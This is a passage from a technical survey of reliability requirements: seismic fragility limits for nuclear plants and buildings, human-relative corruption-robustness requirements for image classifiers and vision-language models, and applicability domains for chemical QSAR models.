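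Engineers also meet the two limits mostly by following design rules. They don't shake a finished reactor building at both levels and count failures. ASCE 43 provides analysis methods and strength formulas, and components designed with them are expected to reach the targets. One exception is seismic isolation, a layer of flexible or sliding bearings between a building and its foundation. A plant has no backup for this layer, so ASCE 43 requires engineers to design and test it for shaking beyond the design earthquake, according to *Seismically Isolated Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), a preliminary staff draft from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

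According to the same draft, American reactor practice had made little use of the grading by then. The traditional approach puts every safety-related component in category 5 and keeps it elastic. Budnitz, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, likewise describes a target of 10⁻⁵ a year for every structure, system or component that contributes significantly to a plant's safety. The staff intended to endorse parts of ASCE 43 and give designers more choice. Chokshi and colleagues estimated the effect of two such choices on a wall at one site. Moving the wall from category 5 to category 4 halved its median capacity, and keeping it in category 5 but letting it distort slightly reduced that capacity by a third.

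### One collapse limit for buildings

ASCE 7 targets a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Talaat and Coman describe how the standard derives the maximum considered earthquake from this target. Engineers take the level of shaking exceeded at a site 4 × 10⁻⁴ times a year and adjust it until a building with a 10% chance of collapse at the adjusted level would meet the target. The design earthquake is two-thirds as strong, so the ratio between the two levels is 1.5, as in ASCE 43.

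Only the stronger earthquake has a stated collapse limit. The standard fills in the rest of the curve by assuming a spread of 0.6, which implies a 2.5% chance of collapse in the design earthquake. A building with a spread of 0.3 could have the same 10% chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake, but at one and a half times that shaking, its chance of collapse would be 53%, compared with 27% for a building with the assumed spread.

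For critical buildings, the standard multiplies the design forces by an importance factor of up to 1.5. If this raises the median capacity by the same proportion, the chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake falls from 10% to 2.5%. ideCAD, a maker of structural engineering software, lists the same 2.5% for the most critical category in the 2016 edition. Its guide calls such values notional because they express what the code committee intended, and neither experience nor detailed analysis has validated them.

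ASCE 7 also makes an exception to the yearly target by capping the maximum considered earthquake at a level that doesn't depend on how often earthquakes occur. Where the cap applies, engineers design for weaker shaking than the target requires, and the risk of collapse can exceed 1% in 50 years.

### Cliff-edge effects

A steep fragility curve is dangerous if the steep part starts just past the design level, but does little harm if it lies far above any likely shaking. The IAEA uses the term "cliff edge effect" for an abrupt change to severely abnormal conditions after a small change in an input.

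Floods show this most clearly. The designers of the Le Blayais nuclear plant in France had planned for a flood level of 5.02 metres. In a December 1999 storm, waves got over obstacles as high as 5.3 metres and washed away part of a dike. Water ran through an underground gallery into two units and disabled half of the essential cooling-water pumps in one of them. The other half kept working, so the operators could cope. The IAEA concludes that underestimating a flood by even 30 centimetres can have serious consequences for safety.

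Damage from shaking usually grows more gradually, but it can increase suddenly if soil under the whole site liquefies, neighbouring structures collide, or a slope gives way. The IAEA adds a landslide to its example plant and assumes that the slope holds in shaking up to 0.8 g and always fails above that. The plant's yearly failure frequency then rises from 8.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.26 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the goal of 10⁻⁵. The slope would have to hold up to 0.96 g for the plant to meet the goal.

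In a second version of the example, engineers replace these assumptions with calculated fragility curves for the plant and the slope, and the total drops to 1.02 × 10⁻⁵. A more refined analysis of the slope then brings it to 9.63 × 10⁻⁶, just within the goal. Both reductions come from the analysis alone, since neither the plant nor the slope has been strengthened. The IAEA acknowledges that, in a real assessment, the difference between the last two figures would probably be too small to matter, given the precision of the calculations.

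A plant can also have a steep curve without any single dramatic failure, if it depends on many components of similar strength. Suppose ten components each just meet the ASCE 43 limits, they fail independently, and losing any one disables the plant. Then the plant has a 10% chance of failure in the design earthquake and a 65% chance at 1.5 times that shaking. Real plants have backups, and an earthquake tends to make components fail together, so the true figures would be different, but a plant doesn't automatically meet the limits that its components meet.

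To find such cases, the IAEA compares the shaking at a plant's 10% and 1% points. A spread of 0.3 gives a ratio of 1.37, so the agency recommends a closer look if the ratio is below 1.4. This check needs a full fragility curve. The simplest kind of margin assessment produces only the 1% point, and engineers then assume a spread, usually 0.3, so the ratio can't reveal a cliff edge.

### Choosing a measure of shaking

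All these curves depend on how engineers measure shaking. They can use, for example, peak acceleration or spectral acceleration, which is the peak response of a simple oscillator that sways at the same rate as the building. Allin Cornell, one of the four researchers behind the 1980 load factors, and Nicolas Luco set out two criteria for choosing between such measures.

A measure of ground shaking is *efficient* if a structure responds similarly to different earthquakes with the same value of that measure, so an engineer needs fewer simulations. If the logarithm of the response has a standard deviation of 0.6 at a given value, the engineer needs about 36 earthquake records to estimate the median response with a standard error of 10%. If the standard deviation is 0.3, nine records are enough.

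A measure is *sufficient* if nothing else about the earthquake helps to predict the response once the measure's value is known. To check this, engineers plot the remaining variation in response against the earthquake's magnitude and its distance from the site. A trend in either plot means the measure is not sufficient.

Sufficiency matters because engineers use fragility curves at sites with different kinds of earthquakes. If a measure isn't sufficient, the curve partly reflects the mix of earthquake records used to build it, and it may be wrong for a site where long, distant earthquakes are more common. A novelty measure could have the same problem when the inputs in use differ from the test inputs.

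Peak acceleration fails this test because, as the IAEA notes, short earthquakes close to a site do less damage than distant ones with the same peak. Duration and the number of shaking cycles also matter. In 2011 an earthquake near the North Anna plant in Virginia reached 0.23 g, just over one and a half times the design value of 0.15 g, and did no relevant damage to safety equipment. By peak acceleration alone, the plant had survived shaking at the second ASCE 43 level. But the shaking lasted only about two seconds, so it is weak evidence of how the plant would perform in a minute of shaking at the same peak.

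The measure's efficiency also affects the two limits, because part of a fragility curve's spread comes from the measure and not from the structure. A more efficient measure gives a steeper curve for the same building, so the building's chance of failure at "1.5 times the design earthquake" can depend on which measure the engineer multiplies by 1.5.

### Where fragility curves come from

Most fragility curves for buildings come from computer models. An engineer runs a model through a set of recorded earthquakes, scaling each one up until the model collapses. The shaking levels that caused collapse give the median capacity and the spread, which the engineer widens to allow for errors in the model. *ATC 63 Methodology for Evaluating Seismic Collapse Safety of Archetype Buildings* (2008) describes how to apply this approach to code requirements. Engineers design a set of typical buildings that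 follow the rules under review and calculate how likely they are to collapse.

Nuclear engineers more often build a plant's curve from the curves of its parts. They work out which combinations of failures would disable the plant, then calculate the chance that any of them occurs at each level of shaking. When only the 1% point is available, they use the generic spread of 0.3, which the IAEA checked against studies of 18 American plants. With that spread, the median capacity is about twice the 1% point.

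Real earthquakes have provided few direct tests. The IAEA reviewed nine nuclear plants that had experienced significant earthquakes. None suffered relevant damage to safety equipment from the shaking itself, even where it met or exceeded the design level. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, inspectors had found no sign of significant damage to safety equipment before the tsunami flooded the plant about 45 minutes after the earthquake.

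This record is encouraging, but it cannot confirm a limit of 1% or even 10%. If the nine cases were independent trials at the design level, the absence of failures would support only a 28% limit on the chance of failure. A 10% limit would need 29 such cases, and a 1% limit would need 299. The actual evidence is weaker because four of the nine plants went through the same earthquake and some had shaking well below their design level. Japanese plants also had to meet an extra, severe load requirement that other countries don't use. The IAEA concludes that the plants had some margin, but that its size can't be calculated from these events because no plant lost a fundamental safety function.

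Ordinary buildings have collapsed in earthquakes, so they offer a better check on the models, but the models do not always match what happened. For short, stiff buildings, models have predicted far more collapses than engineers find after real earthquakes. In places with very strong shaking, code-compliant buildings may be less safe than intended. *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High Seismic Regions* (2024), from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, found that the calculated risk of collapse was higher in such places for every type of building it modelled, mainly because stronger ground motion makes a building sway further, while the distance it can sway before collapsing stays the same.

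## Image recognition required to hold up under visual change

The earthquake rule for nuclear plants limits the chance of failure at two levels of shaking. In 2020 Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University, proposed similarly setting an acceptable failure rate for learned systems at each of several degrees of departure from the training distribution, but he didn't supply the rates. Two later studies came closer to a working requirement. In both, researchers blurred, darkened or frosted photographs, measured how well people still recognized what was in them, and compared neural networks' performance with people's.

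### Failure rates in safety standards

Lohn meant his graded rates to be used alongside industries' existing integrity levels. For equipment that runs continuously, these levels correspond roughly to failure rates per hour rather than per use.

| Approximate failures per hour | Cars (ISO 26262) | Aircraft software (DO-178C) | Many industries (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | | A | |
| 10⁻⁸ | D | | 4 |
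| 10⁻⁷ | B and C | B | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | A | | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | | C | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | | D | |

In cars, level D applies to faults such as an airbag that inflates by mistake, and level B to failed brake lights. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen metro's doors are at level 3 and its interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is at level 4. The paper equates level 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, the strict end of that level.

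Image classifiers fall far short of such rates. When Lohn wrote, the best networks mislabelled more than one in ten photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Even with five guesses per photograph, they missed the right label at least 1% of the time. A system that processes ten images a second would need an error rate of about three in a hundred million to reach level D for aircraft. This calculation treats every wrong label as a failure of the whole system, which overstates the risk for a car that photographs the same pedestrian dozens of times. But consecutive images look alike, so mistakes tend to repeat, and the gap is enormous either way. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that a classifier that fails once in 100 million images would still be unusable in a car if the acceptable rate is one in a billion, which testers would need about three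 billion trials without a failure to establish.

Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Two car components at level B can together reach level D if they fail independently. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this idea to driverless freight trains. The researchers conclude that a single detector that relies on neural networks could not reach level 3, so they propose two independent detectors. The train treats the track as blocked if either one reports an obstacle. They suggest that the two detectors could be differently trained networks.

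For software, the rates in the table are mostly targets that nobody measures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that engineers count random failures in hardware, but for software they follow development methods that get stricter at higher levels. Strict methods are not enough for a learned system, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The car industry's guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, assumes that somebody has already derived a target error rate for the learned component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that nobody has derived one for cars with conditional automation, in which the driver need not watch the road.

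### Lohn's graded failure rates

Under Lohn's proposal, certifiers would define degrees of novelty, estimate how often a system will encounter each one, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. He mentioned the Mahalanobis distance as one possible measure of novelty, but thought certifiers might only be able to define qualitative levels, such as in-distribution, near-distribution, and somewhat, far and very far out of distribution. Testers would then measure performance at each level on real examples, filling any gaps with artificial ones. The proposal outlines a performance envelope but doesn't give values for r(d).

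The car standard already includes a similar grading. Engineers assign a level by rating how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the situation, and how easily the driver can control it. For the most severe harm in a situation that drivers can hardly control, the level is D if the situation is common and only A if it is very rare. By Lohn's approximate rates, the standard allows a hundred times more failures in the rare case. However, the grading depends on how rare a situation is on the road, which can differ from how rare it is in the training data.

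Lohn tested how performance declines in practice by degrading 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths. He used three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch that hid part of the image, and many small patches that hid about the same area. He then ran five networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) on the degraded images without retraining them.

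The curves had very different shapes. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Every network did worse with many small patches than with one large one. The two VGG networks were comparatively stable when the brightness changed. Inception and Xception were comparatively stable under noise, but Inception did poorly when the brightness changed, so a network's curve for one degradation poorly predicted its curve for another.

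Lohn concluded that calling such networks brittle is misleading. The word implies that a system works very well inside its limits and breaks just outside them, whereas these networks weren't reliable enough inside and mostly declined gradually outside. A gradual decline helps in specifying an envelope, because the error rate between two tested levels is then unlikely to be much worse than at the levels themselves. But the steepness of his curves depends partly on the noise strengths he chose. He stopped at milder levels of speckle noise and salt-and-pepper noise because they hurt the networks more than they would hurt people. He based the comparison with people on an earlier experiment and didn't test people on the photographs himself.

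Lohn found the same pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer whose accuracy fell faster than people's as the speech became harder to recognize. It got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of sentences read aloud, compared with 5.0% for people. Error rates were 22.9% for the machine and 22.2% for people with Indian accents, and 21.6% and 11.8% with real background noise. Some of these accents and noises may have been in the training data, as Lohn acknowledged, so the results show how error grows with difficulty more clearly than how it grows with novelty.

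### Systems that cannot stop

An alternative to grading the error on novel inputs is to detect those inputs and refuse to act on them. Lohn accepts that this works when a driver can take over. This also fits the car standard, which gives a lower integrity level to faults that a driver can easily control. Detection becomes less valuable as automation increases, because there is less often someone to take over. Lohn's examples of systems with no one to take over in time are the car without a steering wheel, military systems that have lost contact with their operators, and cyber defences that must act faster than a person can.

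A system may also respond to a novel image by relying more on its other sensors, such as radar. It then uses fewer components, so its safety depends on how often this happens and how well the remaining sensors work in the same conditions. A detector alone doesn't estimate the error on novel inputs. In Lohn's view, certifiers must estimate this error whenever the learned component is the only option or the system can't meet its safety target without it.

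### A requirement based on what people can see

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues wrote requirements that a program can check. Their principle is that a change to an image should not affect a network's decision if it doesn't affect a person's. To apply it, they needed a measure of how much an image has changed and an experiment to find how much change people tolerate.

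The strength setting of a distortion is a poor measure of change. Brightening a dark photograph by a fixed amount may make a car easier to see, while the same amount may wash out a bright photograph. Hu and colleagues instead used *visual information fidelity*, which estimates how much of the information in the original a viewer can still extract. The method splits both images into patterns of different sizes and orientations, treats the distortion as a weakening of each pattern plus some noise, and adds further noise to represent the limits of human vision. It then calculates how much information gets through in each case:

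**visual change = 1 − (information from the distorted image / information from the original)**

Visual change is 0 for the original image and approaches 1 as the distortion destroys all the information in the image. Hu and colleagues also set it to 0 if a second measure indicates that the change is invisible, or if the distortion improves the image. In published examples, a photograph with barely visible frost has a visual change of 0.005, and two with heavier frost have values of 0.71 and 0.96.

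The researchers chose the distortions using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Of the 50 distortions in two software collections, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept eight, each for a different hazard.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. For every distortion, the researchers had 1,000 pairs of original and distorted photographs, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the threshold where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They found a second threshold the same way for consistency, which is how often people gave a distorted image the same label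 as its original.

| Distortion | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
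| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

The researchers tested four distortions on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller and blurrier than ImageNet's. Some of the thresholds look unstable. When contrast changed, people became inconsistent long before they became inaccurate on ImageNet, but they became inaccurate first on CIFAR-10.

The method tends to produce a higher threshold, and so a more demanding requirement for the network, when the experiment is small, because a small experiment is less likely to detect a real drop in human accuracy. The threshold also depends on viewing time, since people who look for longer than a fifth of a second would presumably tolerate more distortion.

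For a network, the accuracy requirement with threshold t is:

**accuracy on images with visual change up to t ≥ accuracy on the originals**

As an envelope, d is visual change, D is t, and the limit r(d) is constant at the network's own error rate on clean images. Because the limit is relative, a network with a high error rate can pass. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 meets the accuracy requirement although it recognizes only one car in three, both before and after a change in brightness. Ruling out such a network would require a separate limit on the error rate for clean images, such as an integrity level provides.

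### Checking ResNet50 under Gaussian noise

The researchers drew 200 batches of 50 photographs from ImageNet, added Gaussian noise to each photograph while keeping the visual change within 0.91, and compared ResNet50's accuracy on the noisy and original versions. It was 99.53% accurate on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy images. The drop was 0.0045, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the upper bound on the drop had to be zero or less:

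**0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145**

ResNet50 therefore failed that requirement. It also failed the consistency requirement, with a drop of 0.0011 and a standard deviation of 0.0045. None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, although several had estimated consistency slightly above the required level.

ResNet50's drop of 0.0045 is smaller than its standard deviation, so the test didn't show that noise made the network worse. It showed only that the researchers couldn't rule this out. With that standard deviation, ResNet50 could have passed only by scoring a full percentage point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones, which was impossible because its clean accuracy was already within half a point of 100%. It would have passed if the requirement had allowed a drop of 1.5 points. A safety requirement should fail a network when the evidence is inconclusive,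 but allowing no drop at all makes the requirement almost impossible to meet. Some of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 failed more clearly, including one that fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes of contrast that people tolerate.

The requirement can also be too lenient, because it pools all levels of visual change up to the threshold. Suppose the tolerated range is divided into ten equal bands and a network is 95% accurate on clean images. If it is 95.5% accurate in nine bands and 91% in the tenth, its average is 95.05% and it passes, even though its error rate is 9% in the tenth band and 5% on clean images. An envelope would set a limit in each band. The requirement of Hu and colleagues is still a single error rate inside a domain, although the edge of the domain now comes from a measurement.

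### Whole curves for people and networks

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the work from thresholds to whole curves. They collected about 70,000 judgements of distorted images from 7,718 people, who chose among 16 categories instead of two, and tested 21 networks on the same task. They used 14 distortions, including several kinds of noise and blur.

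Shen and colleagues first examined ImageNet-C, the usual test of this kind since 2019, which applies each distortion to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs at five fixed strengths. They divided the range of visual change into equal steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the range for brightness, 44% for frost, and 33% for motion blur and glass blur. Their own tests, which used randomly chosen strengths, covered between 59% and 100%.

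The gaps affect which network looks best. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5. Two versions of one network had nearly the same score on it, but one was better over the full range of visual change. Another two networks ranked in the opposite order over the full range. Hu and colleagues had found a similar effect with CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent test for small images. The best of seven networks under JPEG compression came fifth when they ranked the networks by their drop in accuracy within the range that people tolerate.

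*Visually continuous corruption robustness* is the name Shen and colleagues gave to average accuracy across the whole range of visual change, with every level counting equally. It equals the area under the accuracy curve. They compared a network with people by a second score:

**1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the network's / area under the human curve)**

A score of 1 means that the network is at least as accurate as people at every level. As an envelope requires, and unlike in a pooled average, doing better at one level can't make up for doing worse at another. A third score measures how far a network outperforms people, which this score leaves out.

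No network matched human accuracy across the whole range, and the largest gaps were for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the best three networks were less accurate than people at most levels but more accurate once the visual change exceeded about 0.85, when there was little left for a person to see. Those three were at least as consistent as people throughout. Under uniform noise, one network was closer to people than a smaller version of itself up to a visual change of 0.8, then dropped rapidly to well below the smaller version. An average would hide such crossovers, which matter if a system often operates in heavy noise.

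The area under a curve differs from the expected error in use because it weights all conditions equally. Shen and colleagues note that a system for the Arctic might need more weight on heavy snow. In an envelope, the exposure distribution would supply these weights.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

People are no longer more robust than the best networks, at least at object recognition. Li and colleagues tested 58 models on the six artificial distortions in LAION-C. In a laboratory, 19 people classified the same kinds of images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one instead of a fifth of a second. The best models did far better than the best person when stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark covered the image. They were about equal on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, but people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

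This comparison picks the best model separately for each condition, so it doesn't show that any single model beats people everywhere. The models also tended to make different mistakes from people. On a scale where 1 means that two observers err on exactly the same images and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, models and people scored between 0 and 0.4. A model can therefore outperform people on average and still fail on images that almost anyone would recognize. Human tolerance remains a sensible minimum, but engineers can now ask for more.

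Newer models that answer questions about images have a different weakness. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 distortions, most of them at three strengths. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly depend on the image, the strongest darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The mildest glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels and looks minor to a person, lowered them by 8.1 points, and turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3. The models are small by current standards, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

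Some distortions reduced accuracy less when they were stronger. The table gives the average loss of accuracy from glass blur on MMBench, in percentage points.

| Model family | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

Saxena and colleagues found that the loss failed to rise steadily with distortion strength in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on the harder MMMU-Pro. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the researchers counted any reversal, and a single answer could cause one on the 869 MMBench questions. On MMMU-Pro, removing the image lowered the score by only 12 points, so distortions had less room to lower it and chance differences had a larger relative effect. But the glass blur result is too large and regular to dismiss.

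It also exposes a problem with the curves that Shen and colleagues fitted, which are smooth and can never rise again as visual change increases. If accuracy dips under mild distortion and then recovers, such a curve averages out the dip. When the fitted loss isn't allowed to fall, the best fit to the three losses for Qwen3-VL is a flat line at about 5.6 points, which understates the loss from mild blur by more than a point. Testers checking an envelope should therefore use the raw error rate in each band, with its confidence bound, rather than a fitted curve that assumes accuracy never recovers.

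The most harmful distortions were largely the same for all the models. Under the strongest upsampling, which enlarges an image by interpolating between its pixels, each of nine models got wrong 29% to 36% of the questions it had answered correctly before. The two-detector design that Gleirscher and colleagues proposed may therefore provide the least protection on the inputs where the system most needs it, even if the two networks are trained differently. If two networks each miss 1% of obstacles independently, they both miss one in 10,000. In conditions where each misses 30%, they both miss 9%, even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

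### Visual change and novelty

Even for people, visual change is not a sufficient measure in the earthquake engineers' sense, because the amount they tolerate also depends on the type of distortion and the kind of image. They tolerate a change of 0.98 from defocus blur but only 0.48 from colour jitter, so an image's score means little unless the distortion is known. With frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84 on ImageNet but only 0.61 on the small images of CIFAR-10.

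Hu and colleagues rightly conclude that a threshold applies only to images like those in the experiment. Within one collection, random subsets with 60% of the images gave statistically similar curves. A manufacturer with a new camera, however, would need to repeat the human experiment, but 5,000 judgements at a fifth of a second each amount to less than 17 minutes of viewing.

Shen and colleagues hoped to save more effort by grouping distortions. People's curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise were statistically indistinguishable, and so were those for five kinds of blur, so one experiment could set the human baseline for a whole group. The networks did about equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise up to a visual change of 0.8, but better with uniform noise beyond that, so testers have to run every network on each kind of noise even if a single human threshold covers them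 all. When *DistortBench* (2026) tested people and models on naming distortions, people identified the over-smoothing left by noise removal 83% of the time, compared with 26% for the average model. The human sample was small, and naming a distortion is a different task from recognizing what a distorted image shows, but the result is one more reason to doubt that a scale of human perception will order images correctly for a network.

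The visual information fidelity scale works for changes to pixels, such as noise, blur and brightness, but Shen and colleagues say it doesn't cover geometric changes. Yet geometric and resampling distortions caused about two-thirds of the drops of more than ten points that Saxena and colleagues recorded on MMBench. A network could meet every threshold in the table from Hu and colleagues and still do badly if someone mounted the camera upside down. Natural shifts, such as real frost, may also affect a network differently from artificial versions.

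The most fundamental problem is that visual change, measured as distance from the original photograph, doesn't depend on what the network was trained on. Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 for a few passes on about 12,000 images with their distortions. Its average accuracy under frost rose from 43% to 58%, and its score relative to people rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Retraining made frosty photographs less novel to the network but did not change their distance from the originals. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports a similar effect on a larger scale, finding that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common distortions, presumably because they encountered them in training.

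A network can make errors on a distorted image because the distortion has destroyed information or because the network hasn't learned to use what is left. Li and colleagues separated these causes to some extent by training a large model on their six distortions, using more than 336,000 images. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on images covered with stickers, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. About 36 of the original 55 points of error on mosaics were therefore due to unfamiliarity. The remaining 19 points are a rough estimate of the error caused by lost information, although a better model might reduce them further.

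For a regulator, one advantage of measuring visual change instead of novelty is that all developers face the same limit, whatever their training data, and extra training can only help. If an envelope used true novelty, a developer who added thousands of frosty photographs to the training set would move frost from the far level to the familiar one, where the allowed error is much smaller. A competitor who left frost out would keep the looser limit for the same weather. An envelope over novelty would have to rely on the limit on total error for this protection, since that limit doesn't depend on the training data.

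## Chemical property models and their applicability domains

Chemists use models to predict a molecule's toxicity and many other properties from its structure. Since 2004 regulators have expected each model to come with an applicability domain, the region of inputs in which they can accept its predictions as reliable. An applicability domain usually depends on the training data, unlike visual change in a photograph. Researchers have plotted error against distance from the training data for many of these models, so the field already has performance curves. In practice they usually reduce each curve to a boundary and classify each prediction as inside or outside it.

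### The OECD principle

Chemists call these models quantitative structure-activity relationships, or QSARs. A program describes each molecule by a list of numbers, such as its weight, its number of rings and how often certain fragments occur. The model learns to predict a measured property from those numbers. Regulators want such predictions because laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and many use animals. Tetko, Sushko and colleagues expected REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, to require registration of more than 30,000 compounds, with tests costing about €5 billion over 11 years (*Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis*, 2008).

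*Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out five conditions for using these models in regulation. A model should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The domain should be defined because any such model simplifies chemistry, so it can be reliable only for some structures and mechanisms.

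OECD guidance defines a model's applicability domain as the space in which it makes predictions "with a given reliability". Requiring higher reliability gives a smaller domain, so one model has a series of domains, one for each level of reliability. That series contains the same information as a performance curve, but the OECD doesn't say which level to use.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes how regulators should judge a single prediction. They check that the input is correct, that the substance is within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable and that it answers the regulatory question. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, they normally discard the prediction, but they may make an exception if, for example, nobody can test the substance and they still need a number. Near the boundary, they look more closely at other evidence, such as how well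 the model predicts similar substances. Good results on those substances can also support a prediction from outside the domain.

Regulators then rate the predictions' uncertainty as low, medium or high, and generally accept the first two. The OECD gives no numerical thresholds because scientists haven't agreed on any, and because an acceptable threshold depends on the property and the purpose. Its framework therefore relies on expert judgement to grade trust. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says the framework records ten years of the agency's practice under REACH.

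Some regulators let these predictions replace an experiment. ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities in medicines, accepts them in place of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to detect chemicals that cause mutations. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* explains that a manufacturer must use two complementary models, one based on expert rules and one fitted statistically to test results. Assessors more often weigh predictions together with experimental data, according to *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* from COM, a British advisory committee.

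### Ways to measure distance

The simplest domain is a range for each descriptor, a number that describes the molecule. One group in the study by Tetko and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest count of each fragment in the training molecules. It treated a new molecule with any count outside those ranges as infinitely far away. But ranges can miss unfamiliar combinations. If the training set contains light molecules with chlorine and heavy ones without it, a heavy molecule with chlorine can fall within both ranges.

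Another group averaged the distance from a new molecule to its *k* nearest training molecules. It set the cut-off at the mean of the same distances within the training set plus half their standard deviation. The factor of one half is a convention. If the distances were normally distributed, this cut-off would put 31% of the training molecules outside the model's domain.

*Leverage* measures distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for the data's spread in each direction, much like the Mahalanobis distance. For a linear model, the variance of the prediction error is proportional to 1 + h, where h is the leverage of the new molecule. The usual cut-off is three times the average leverage of the training set. With five descriptors and the 644 training molecules in the toxicity study, the cut-off is 0.028, where the formula predicts a typical error only 1.4% larger than at zero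 leverage. The cut-off therefore marks where chemists begin to doubt that the linear relationship still holds, rather than where the formula predicts large errors.

Density estimates measure how much training data lies near a new molecule, so a single odd training molecule has little effect on them. To measure disagreement instead, researchers train many versions of a model, often on random resamples of the same data, and take the standard deviation of their predictions. A large spread suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

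These measures can classify the same molecule differently. *QSAR ligand dataset for modelling mutagenicity, genotoxicity, and rodent carcinogenicity* compared 374 compounds with the training data of a mutagenicity model. Nearest-neighbour distance put 24 of them outside the domain, and distance from the centre put 18 outside. Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) complained in *Applicability domain* that the variety of methods makes the domains of different models almost impossible to compare.

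### Distance to model

Tetko and colleagues compared six measures on twelve models of toxicity to *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, a single-celled organism. They tested the models on 449 molecules outside the training set. Disagreement within an ensemble best separated small errors from large ones. It also worked for a simpler model that chemists had built from two descriptors linked to the mechanism of toxicity.

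Some of the error in such tests comes from the laboratory measurements. Repeated measurements had a standard deviation of 0.21 logarithmic units for molecules with a narcotic effect and 0.38 for chemically reactive ones. A curve of error against distance could therefore rise simply because reactive molecules are more common at greater distances.

Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues (2010), in *Applicability domains for classification problems*, applied the same approach to 30 models that predict Ames test results. They used *distance to model* to mean any measure that, on average, rises as prediction accuracy falls. Disagreement within an ensemble was again the best such measure. They concluded that laboratories could halve the cost of testing, with similar accuracy, by testing only the molecules for which the models were unreliable.

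A "distance to model" need not be an actual distance, so Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) avoided the term in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*. They wanted to know when to trust a model that predicts the yield of vaccine production, and compared measures on five public data sets about houses, energy use, abalone and wine. They used each measure to sort the test cases from near to far, then accepted cases in that order until the average error reached a limit. The measure's coverage was the share of cases accepted.

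Ensemble disagreement had the highest average coverage, at 62%, followed by leverage at 48% and the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour at 46%. The ranking varied between data sets. Leverage covered 68% of the Californian housing data, more than ensemble disagreement did, but only 27% of the energy data. A measure that compares angles between data points covered 62% of the energy data but only 5% of the Californian housing data.

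Coverage is a lenient test because it uses a running average, so accurate predictions near the training data offset poor ones further out. If error rises in proportion to a case's rank by distance, the last case accepted has twice the average error. An envelope wouldn't allow this because it limits the error at each distance separately.

Ensemble disagreement is also a poor basis for an envelope, even though it predicts error well. It measures the model's uncertainty rather than the input's novelty, and the models in an ensemble can give the same wrong answer if they share a gap in their training data.

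### Error against the density of training data

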